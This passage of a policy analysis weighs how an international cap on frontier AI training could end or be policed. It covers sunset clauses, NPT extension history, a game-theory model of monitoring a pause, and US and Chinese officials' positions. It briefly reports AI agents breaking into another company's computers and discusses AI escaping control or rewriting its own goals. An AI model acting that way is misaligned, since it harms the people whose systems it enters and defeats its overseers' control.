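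Other governments could negotiate without Pakistan, as they did for the treaty banning landmines. But most countries in the resulting agreement would have stopped already, and India probably wouldn't join unless Pakistan did.

### Stocks of models and chips

A cap on future training runs that leaves existing models alone has the same form as the cut-off treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft is of this kind, while Miotti's, which would withdraw models above the cap, is closer to Hughes's scrapping of half-built battleships. Unlike plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years, a model is usually out of date within a year because developers release better ones. If a treaty stopped those releases, the best model of 2026 would stay near the top for years, and owning it would be more valuable. A follower could ask for access to the old models, or for the right to train up to their level.

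Chips are harder to limit than model capability because the gap between the United States and China is much wider. Equal ceilings on missiles and bombers worked for forces that were 10 per cent apart. A common limit on the capability of each model would cover a comparable gap, since the two countries are months apart. Their total compute differs by a factor of ten or more, so a common limit on it would either make the United States switch off most of its chips or leave China years of building to reach the ceiling. The alternative is a ratio, but Japan's officers spent 12 years attacking one that gave them 60 per cent. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, a ratio based on what the leading laboratories have now would give China about 6 per cent.

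Negotiators may be tempted to equalise only training runs and leave out chips, much as the negotiators of 1972 left out bombers and warheads. That worked for a while because each side was ahead in something. China's strengths in manufacturing and electricity might similarly offset its disadvantage in chips, though neither would help it much in a contest over who has the best model. Otherwise, China would need compensation outside the cap, as Japan received through the promise about Pacific bases. Chip sales linked to inspections are the obvious candidate.

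The number of countries negotiating also mattered. Five governments settled the naval ratios in three months, and two leaders settled the missile ceilings in two days, building on their ministers' earlier work, but 65 countries have not managed to start negotiations on fissile material. A cap negotiated by Washington and Beijing would avoid that deadlock. But countries in Pakistan's position, with a little of the technology and plans for more, would have to decide later whether to obey a limit that others had written. Those with their own chips and engineers could continue development anyway.

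## What do sunset clauses and review dates change?

A government deciding whether to obey a cap that others wrote will want to know when it ends. Xin Qiang's complaint about locking in the present ranking is strong against a permanent cap but much weaker against one that lapses in three years. An end date can also help the leader, because a long pause becomes harder to police over time. But members may later remove the end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent.

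### Four ways out of an agreement

In a paper on how a limit on frontier AI might end, Finke imagines a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. The agreement could expire on a fixed date (a sunset clause), relax after an event such as a breakthrough in safety research, or let one country withdraw while the rest carry on. If it had no exit provision, international law would normally bind each country unless all the others released it or circumstances changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke's example of such a change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building better AI than the members.

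He grades the exits on four criteria. Accuracy means the cap ends when the danger has passed or soon after. Verifiability means everyone can tell when that has happened. Sovereignty means a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and precedent means the same kind of exit has worked in earlier treaties. He expects signatories to care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and least about precedent.

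| Way out | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed expiry | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Relaxation when the world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Relaxation after a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

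A fixed date is easy to check but isn't tied to whether AI has become safer. A safety condition fits the purpose better but is very hard to write. Finke mentions an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon. A condition based on the number of incidents is simpler, but a government that wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

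Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight cases, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that puts off the hardest question. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society, and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. An extension would need agreement, so a country that expected to win the race afterwards could block one. Finke suggests that the consent of some signatories might be enough, though the parties would then have to settle which ones.

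His four criteria do not cover who will be ahead when the cap ends, which is probably the first thing a trailing state would ask.

### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the number on how long a country outside the agreement would take to build a data centre if it already had enough chips for a training run at the cap. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt data centre, roughly the size he thinks such a run needs, is 12 months, but one developer has finished a frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when it saw construction begin could therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, as almost three quarters of the agreements in a sample of 86 had longer notice periods.

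If no outsider were capable of this, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out, partly because such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea used another in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments still do not accept that it legally left.

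A short notice period for withdrawal would let a trailing state leave quickly if the cap turned out to be a trap, but the leader could leave just as quickly and would have more chips ready to use.

### What an expiry date offers a trailing state

An expiry date limits how much a country loses by misjudging the other side. If Beijing signed a three-year cap and then concluded that Washington had wanted containment all along, it would lose three years at most. It would also have bargaining power, because Washington would need its consent to extend the cap. Chinese negotiators could ask for more chips or a higher cap in return.

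Finke points out that if developers were confident the parties would not renew the cap, they could prepare for a burst of development before it expired. They could stockpile chips, collect data and try out methods on small models without breaking the cap. Japan did something similar when it began designing the *Yamato* two years before the naval limits lapsed. An AI agreement might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

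The side with more compute would gain most when a cap ended. Suppose a cap of 4 × 10^26 FLOP has lasted long enough for the follower to catch up. The leader has a million advanced chips and the follower has 100,000, each running at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. A hundred days after the cap ends, the leader could have finished a run of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The follower could have finished one of about 3.5 × 10^26, which is less than the old cap. The leader's largest run would then be almost nine times the follower's. If it was four times the follower's before the treaty, the follower would now be further behind than when the treaty began.

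Raising the cap in steps would help the follower, and Finke expects any relaxation to be gradual. If the parties doubled the cap and then waited eight months, the follower would have time to finish a run at the new level before the next increase. But after each doubling, a run at the new cap would take the follower twice as long as the last unless it got more chips. A trailing state should therefore care at least as much about its chip supply during the agreement as about the agreement's end date.

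### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is one of the closest treaty precedents for a cap that lets the leaders keep what they have. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

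Selezneva (2025) explains in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* that the NPT's length was a compromise. After 25 years, a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not choose to end the treaty immediately.

The conference met in New York in April 1995, with 175 countries taking part. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 of them, and eight more joined later. Indonesia led a group of 11, later 14, that wanted renewable terms of 25 years. The treaty required only a majority, which Canada's proposal had. But a bitter vote would have damaged the treaty, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, estimated that possibly a third of the members would not have accepted indefinite extension without something in return.

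Indonesia and South Africa worked out what that would be. As Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe it, the package had three parts besides the extension:

- Review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings before each one, would look at future steps as well as past conduct.
- A list of principles called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, negotiations on ending the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
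- A resolution on the Middle East supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab governments insisted on this because Israel had not joined the treaty.

Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, president of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995), avoided a vote by asking the delegates to agree that a majority existed. Nobody objected, and the conference's decision says that "as a majority exists", the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

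Several governments complained minutes after the NPT was extended indefinitely. In the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate said that a secret ballot would have gone differently and that permanence gave the nuclear powers "a carte blanche". He argued that renewable 25-year terms would have been permanent in practice, but would have kept a legal occasion to judge whether the nuclear powers had done their part. Nigeria's delegate thought that indefinite extension made disarmament less urgent. Iran's called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", although the extension does not depend on the other promises, which the decision only emphasises in its preamble. Even China, one of the five nuclear powers, said the decision should not be read as giving them a permanent right to keep the weapons.

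The nuclear powers kept some of the promises they made when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995. Governments finished the text of the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect. Talks on banning the production of bomb material have not begun, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The two largest arsenals did shrink, to about a quarter of the 40,000 warheads that Malaysia's delegate cited in 1995. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of that reduction than the treaty's review conferences do, but making the treaty permanent did not prevent it.

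The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A campaigner quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for frustrating disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. That is a good reason not to blame the 1995 bargain for everything, but the 2015 dispute was about a conference on the Middle East zone, one of the promises that had helped to secure the extension.

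Review dates and sunset clauses differ mainly in what happens when talks fail. A treaty continues after a failed review, so countries that like the present terms can wait, but a limit with a sunset clause ends unless it is renewed, so its supporters have to offer something to keep it. New START had a sunset clause. The United States and Russia used its only permitted extension in 2021 but agreed on no successor, and the limits expired five years later.

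Threatening to let a limit expire helps only a country that could manage without the limit. Malaysia and Nigeria could make little use of this threat in 1995, because if the NPT had collapsed, countries near them might have built nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, a sunset clause would give Brazil much less influence than China, because China could credibly threaten to resume the race and Brazil could not.

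### Why a mutual pause gets harder to police

Gan also uses his model of a leader and a follower to study a pause by both countries. Each stops improving its AI models but continues its safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale, a 12-month joint pause cuts the risk of a global catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent. A 24-month pause cuts it to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause to about 2 per cent. But if the follower carries on after the leader reaches the top, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

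But both countries keep installing chips while they wait. A follower that secretly resumed development on the first day would need 12 months to match the halted leader. If it first complied for a year, it would have four times as much compute and would need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The response window therefore shrinks by more than half over two years, though the gap between their models has not changed.

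A shorter window requires better monitoring. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ξ / w,

where ξ measures how tempting it is. But each country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it gets from the agreement.

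In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The temptation is

ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.38.

Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, and monitoring lowers that payoff by 27 per unit of m, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterring cheating requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

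| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |

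Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting. If monitoring is cheaper, the countries can buy more of it. The calculation stops at 31.8 months because a follower that started cheating later would not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would agree to start at the original price, but they could at half that price.

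These dates depend on invented numbers. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and describes the dates as boundaries for the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Other inputs can change the pattern as well as the dates. If the example's catastrophe risks are replaced with the higher ones from the simulation, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The threat to restart becomes believable after about six months, and cooperation is supportable only from then until month 10.4.

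The standard for deterrence is also lower than it may sound. At the start of the main example, the required monitoring catches a cheat in time in only 32 per cent of cases. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile under the example's payoffs, but an American president would probably want better odds. If a secret programme could use the chips that accumulate during a pause, the time left to respond to it gets shorter. That general point is more reliable than any of the figures.

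### What length of sunset follows?

An end date reduces the need for inspection. If the pause ends before a cheating follower could catch up, the follower cannot overtake the leader during the pause, even if its cheating goes undetected. In the main example, this holds for any pause shorter than 12 months. A longer pause needs monitoring until the time remaining is less than the catch-up time. Monitoring is worthwhile until month 18.9, when catching up would take another 6.9 months, which suggests a pause of at most about 26 months.

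The same calculation gives much shorter pauses for stronger followers. The last column is only a rough guide, because Gan's game does not model how the two governments would behave as the end date approached.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Monitoring is worth its cost until | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12 months | Month 18.9 | About 26 months |
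| 27% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 | About 15 months |
| 42% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 | About 9 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months | Never | About 4 months |

The estimates of Chinese compute discussed earlier are closest to the second row, so 15 months is a better guess for the United States and China than 26. Halving the cost of monitoring would raise that guess to about 28 months. Finke's agreement and the standstill in Plan A would each last five years, so both would need much better monitoring than Gan assumes, or some other way to protect the response window.

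Renewing a short pause doesn't restore the lost time, because the chips installed during the first term are still there when the second begins. Later terms would have to be shorter, or inspections would have to improve before each renewal.

The parties could instead stop adding chips. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new chips would let the pause last much longer. But the freeze would also preserve the American advantage in compute while it lasted. China would find a 15-month pause easier to accept than a ten-year freeze on chips, even if the freeze were easier to police.

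### The risk of waiting, or of letting an agreement lapse

A sunset clause relies on governments being able to impose the limit again if they need it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that they may not be able to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses its draft agreement as his model of what governments might one day want to do, and lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to do it.

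He rates five of these as almost impossible to reverse. One is the discovery of better training methods, because researchers can't unlearn them. The compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of its previous level in the slowest estimate he cites, which is the one used earlier, and to a sixtieth in the fastest. Without limits on research, a five-year cap would therefore become much less restrictive before anyone voted to raise it.

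Once a dangerous model exists, a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models come to about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training.

Other losses, such as the spread of chips to places inspectors don't know about, would be hard but not impossible to reverse. Barnett considers a government's refusal to admit inspectors reversible, because governments can change their minds.

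He recommends acting early because nobody will be able to see the point of no return before passing it. On its own, this argument is too convenient, since it would have justified acting early in any year. It is more persuasive for the modest measures he proposes, such as tracking chips, reporting what new models can do, and exchanging information with China. These would be useful even if governments never imposed a cap. But he also wants to use export controls on chipmaking machines to keep chip production concentrated in a few countries. Trailing states would bear the burden of those controls before any limit applied to the leader.

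If Barnett is right, an agreement could be hard to revive once it expired. Owners could move their chips out of the declared data centres within months, and finding them again might take years. The parties could reduce this danger by giving the cap an end date but making the chip register and inspections permanent. Washington might like that arrangement, but Beijing would have to keep admitting foreign inspectors long after the cap had ended, and would probably want something permanent in return, such as access to chips.

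## Which terms have trailing and leading states said they would accept?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to accept a cap on frontier AI, regardless of how long it would last or which country would go first. They had agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about AI incidents, and to set some "joint guardrails" that neither had defined. But statements by officials and advisers in both countries since 20 September showed what they dislike about limits. Some object to the motive behind a proposal or to rules that treat countries unequally. Others could object to the order in which countries take on duties, which leader-first designs try to fix. The objection to any restraint at all is the hardest to answer.

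### What the two presidents agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face's. Beijing would want to know within hours whether this was an accident or an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build, so it doesn't require the leader to give up any of its lead or the follower to slow down.

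At the White House on 24 September, Xi called China and the United States "leading nations" in AI, with the capability and responsibility to keep it under human control. He also wanted competition to be "healthy" and said Chinese companies hoped for fair treatment in the United States, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, China's position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must act first. Xi may only have been claiming equal status, as a Chinese leader in Washington probably would. But if China considers itself a leader, it might resent a treaty that named it as the follower, even one that gave it extra time. A trigger based on capability would avoid this problem because it names no country.

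The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same day, however, a news aggregator reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). On 20 November, Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

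Trump's statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by an international body but not to a bargain with Xi. The only known content of the meeting came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two sides agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement may be a modest extension of that promise, and it would not slow any company's training.

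The dialogue planned for November may not have happened. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The status of the incident channel was also unclear.

### Chinese warnings that stop short of slowing down

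A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about the risk of an "intelligence explosion", which usually means a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve themselves. The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

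Premier Li Qiang had already warned a conference in Dalian in June that there were "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and that there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. These statements and the September safety framework make it hard to argue that Chinese officials think the danger is imaginary. But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

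Chinese companies seem less worried. Zhipu (Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, they would see a cap as giving up a valuable product to prevent a danger they doubt. Chinese officials might disagree, but Chinese negotiators would have to consider both views.

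Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the Chinese security services, also raised containment in a front-page article on 26 November in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. He accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals by decoupling their economies, breaking supply chains and applying their laws abroad. But he also argued that technology was developing faster than institutions and that China needed to legislate faster on AI, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026).

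Fu also wants China to depend less on foreign technology and build up reserves of strategic materials. If Beijing followed his advice successfully, American chips would become less valuable to it each year as a reward for accepting inspections.

The state-run press was more dismissive of slowing down. A New York Times opinion article had predicted that Beijing would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so American researchers who feared losing the lead should wait. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* called this fiction. It contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development", but did not say which reasons for slowing would not be arbitrary.

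### "Development is paramount"

Senior Chinese advisers gave a more detailed reply on 2 December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. On 30 November, shortly before the forum opened, Amodei and Altman had each published an essay on the pace of AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could protect its model weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost".

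The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Ma Jihua predicted in September that no American company would really slow down, so the delay is some evidence against his prediction. But as in August, Anthropic was waiting for its own safeguards and asked for nothing in return. One of those safeguards also makes American models harder to steal, which a suspicious reader in Beijing could see as containment.

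Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, was not persuaded. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one concern or another. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. He objects to restraint itself, so he would object equally to a cap written in Beijing.

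Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the motives of the people proposing a slowdown. He thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. But he would support rules requiring companies to report incidents, and he would treat AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

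Gong's comparison with aviation could lead to stricter rules than he may intend. Aviation regulators can ground aircraft already in service. In March 2019, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, two days before the United States did. A similar system for AI would have no fixed cap, but a regulator could stop a model that failed its tests, much as in Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty. China might well accept this if its own regulator made the decision, but it would find an international network without a Chinese member much harder to accept.

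Incident reporting also needs an agreed definition of an incident, as Gong pointed out. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers seems to qualify. An agent that tries and fails, or a model that misbehaves only in a test, is a less obvious case. It is also unclear who must report a failure of an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. Washington and Beijing could settle these questions without discussing who is ahead. Finke's option of relaxing a cap after a period without incidents would also need an agreed definition of an incident.

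The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that even the best developers might be unable to predict when a model would break through its limits, according to The Free Press Journal. A regulator can measure compute before training starts, but may not discover that a system can rewrite its own goals until it has done so. This makes the limit Gao would accept harder to enforce than the compute limits he rejects.

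None of these advisers speaks for the Chinese government, but they are closer to it than the newspaper commentators who replied to Amodei in September. Their statements about acceptable limits are also more specific than anything in the official accounts of the two summits.

### What China asks of leading states

China's standing proposals predate this dispute. In October 2023 it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance. The initiative supports testing AI systems according to risk and keeping them under human control. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. China wants discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation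 organisation.

These proposals mostly call for leading states to share technology and stop restricting access to it. None calls for those states to build less capable models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an account of China's policy, presents the release of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download, as part of the foundation for governance. China's AI+ International Cooperation Initiative also emphasises development and openness. A treaty that required frontier models to stay closed would conflict with this policy even if its cap were high enough for Chinese companies.

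An identical cap fits the demand for equal rules fairly well, but it fits the demand for equal rights less well if the leader may keep models that nobody else may build. Leader-first rules are deliberately unequal, but they favour the trailing state, and China could defend them by pointing to the leader's greater power.

Some Chinese researchers have made that argument. In February, the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi wrote in China Daily that countries with advanced AI bear "a greater responsibility" to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. He thought it better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success. Of the Chinese statements described here, this comes closest to endorsing leader-first limits. But Zeng does not say that China should wait until the United States has acted, and after Xi's remarks in September, the phrase "countries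 with advanced AI" seems to include China.

### What American officials say about the lead

At the end of the September summit, Trump rejected any slowdown. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He added that some people put the lead at two years. According to CBS News, he did not want to open American AI to China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

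In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its controls. Trump estimates that the country already has such a lead. If he is right, American companies could stop for about a year without losing first place. If ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is more accurate, the United States has about half as much room for caution as Trump thinks. He does not want to use even the room he thinks it has, which supports Qian's doubt that a larger lead would make Washington comfortable with slowing down.

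The same problem appears in Amodei's plan. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Qian also describes an argument against slowing down that would apply even if the United States had a very large lead in the best models. According to this argument, the United States is strong at the frontier while China is good at using and selling AI, so any slowdown gives up the one American advantage.

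Trump's refusal to open up rules out much of Plan A, which would publish American training methods and admit Chinese auditors. Plan A also has other countries host American data centres in exchange for obeying a cap. They could not do so under a policy Trump announced on 20 November, which will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

Trump's position on chips is more flexible. He told reporters that he would sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none. But he said that if the United States did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", which is an argument for selling. His Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to WGCU. The United States had reportedly tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Nobody in the administration seems to have offered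 to relax them in return for inspections or a limit on AI.

Amodei's November essay proposed domestic limits that would bind American companies first. He wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers deploy new capabilities, and an American safety body that could block unsafe capability jumps. The wait might reduce the lead only slightly, for the same reason that the longer release delays discussed by ChinaTalk might. A binding speed limit could reduce it much more. These are one company's proposals, and the administration has been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In September, Vice President JD Vance called such a request a "Trojan horse", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

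Congress has no common position. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already warned that a slowdown would make the United States lose its edge. Democrats responded to the September summit by warning against looser rules on selling chips to China. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited scientists' warnings that AI could escape human control. Neither said in these remarks what China would have to do in return. A president who traded chips for Chinese restraint could face opposition from members who dislike the restraint and from members who dislike the chip sales.

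### India, Brazil, Europe and Canada

India, Brazil, the European Union and Canada are not known to have accepted or rejected a cap since 20 September, or to have asked the leaders to slow down first. This is weak evidence of what their governments think, because no major power has shown them a draft treaty. Their earlier policies give some indication of what they might say.

India may share Gao's objection. Its national AI guidelines, published in November 2025, list "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles. But the principle concerns domestic regulation, and India could still support restraint by the United States and China while exempting its own developers. In the ozone and climate talks, India was among the governments that pushed hardest for rich and poor countries to have different duties.

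At a summit in Brazil in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China, issued a joint statement on AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and rules that met the needs of developing countries. Neither an American-led club nor an agreement between Trump and Xi would meet the first demand. The BRICS leaders did not propose a cap or a deadline for the leading countries to act.

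The European Union's AI Act already applies one threshold to everyone. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The rule covers any company that sells in Europe, so in practice it falls mainly on the largest American developers. The Union has thus shown that it will impose extra duties on the leaders without naming them, but the rule does not stop anyone from training a larger model.

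Canada worries about having to choose between larger powers. In January 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that middle powers absent from the table would end up on the menu. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to depend on a dominant state or the largest technology companies. A guardrail negotiated by "the two of us", as Trump put it, would leave Canada in the position Carney warned about. Countries with less power than China to do anything about being excluded could then have the same complaint that China made in September.

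### Which objections can a design answer?

The table sorts the main statements since 20 September by what the speaker chiefly objects to. Several speakers made more than one point.

| Speaker | Main objection | What the speaker would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, 24 September | Unfair treatment of Chinese companies | Joint responsibility for keeping AI under human control |
| Trump, 26 September | Restraint as such, and sharing with China | A dialogue and an incident channel |
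| Trump, 19 and 20 November | Regulation, especially if global | Undefined guardrails agreed with Xi |
| Fu Xiaoqiang, 26 November | Motive and unequal rules | Faster Chinese legislation on AI |
| Global Times, late November | Restraint as such | Cooperation on secure and controllable AI |
| Gao Wen, 2 December | Restraint as such | Limits on systems that exceed their design or rewrite their goals |
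| Gong Ke, 2 December | Motive | Safety rules like those in aviation, and incident reporting |

Nobody in the table objects to the order in which states would take on obligations. This is surprising, because China has insisted in nuclear talks for more than 40 years that the leading powers go first. One explanation is that asking the United States to slow down AI first would imply that China was willing to slow down second. China can make that demand in nuclear talks while it expands its much smaller arsenal, but it has less reason to make it in AI if it does not want its own companies to slow down at all. Leader-first designs may therefore address an objection that Chinese officials are not currently making.

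They could still help answer doubts about motive. Gong distrusts company heads who have something to gain, and a rule that visibly hurt American companies would be better evidence of sincerity than another essay. The six-week delay was probably too short, and too closely tied to Anthropic's own security, to provide that evidence. A longer halt with an invitation to China might do better, although Trump has already rejected one.

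An identical cap answers the complaint about unequal rules only for rules in the treaty, and Fu's examples all fall outside it. A Chinese company could have the same legal right as an American one to train at 10^26 FLOP and still be unable to buy the chips. Washington could address his complaint by relaxing its chip controls under either design, or without any limit at all. But those controls also protect the lead that Trump says he will keep.

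No design answers the objection to restraint itself. A sunset clause makes restraint less burdensome by shortening it, and a high cap does so by postponing it, but neither gives Gao or Trump a reason to accept it. Gao does not want one worry or another to hold back development, while Trump does not want to lose the race. An agreement that guaranteed the American lead might reassure Trump but would not reassure Gao, who would see China restricted for the benefit of the leading country.

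Gao and Amodei both worry about systems that change themselves in ways their developers did not intend, so Gao's exception might be a basis for agreement. If technical experts found a reliable test for that kind of self-modification, a treaty could limit it and leave ordinary training alone. Beijing would have to decide whether Zhipu's planned self-training model was ordinary development or the sort of system Gao would restrict, and that decision would show how much it was prepared to give up.

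Trump has not described any exception of this kind. He refused to slow AI development in September but announced guardrails in November. During that period, growing technology outages in the United States led him to replace the White House's cyber director. No new treaty proposal explains the change. If the outages helped cause it, a serious incident could do more to change his terms than a better-designed cap.
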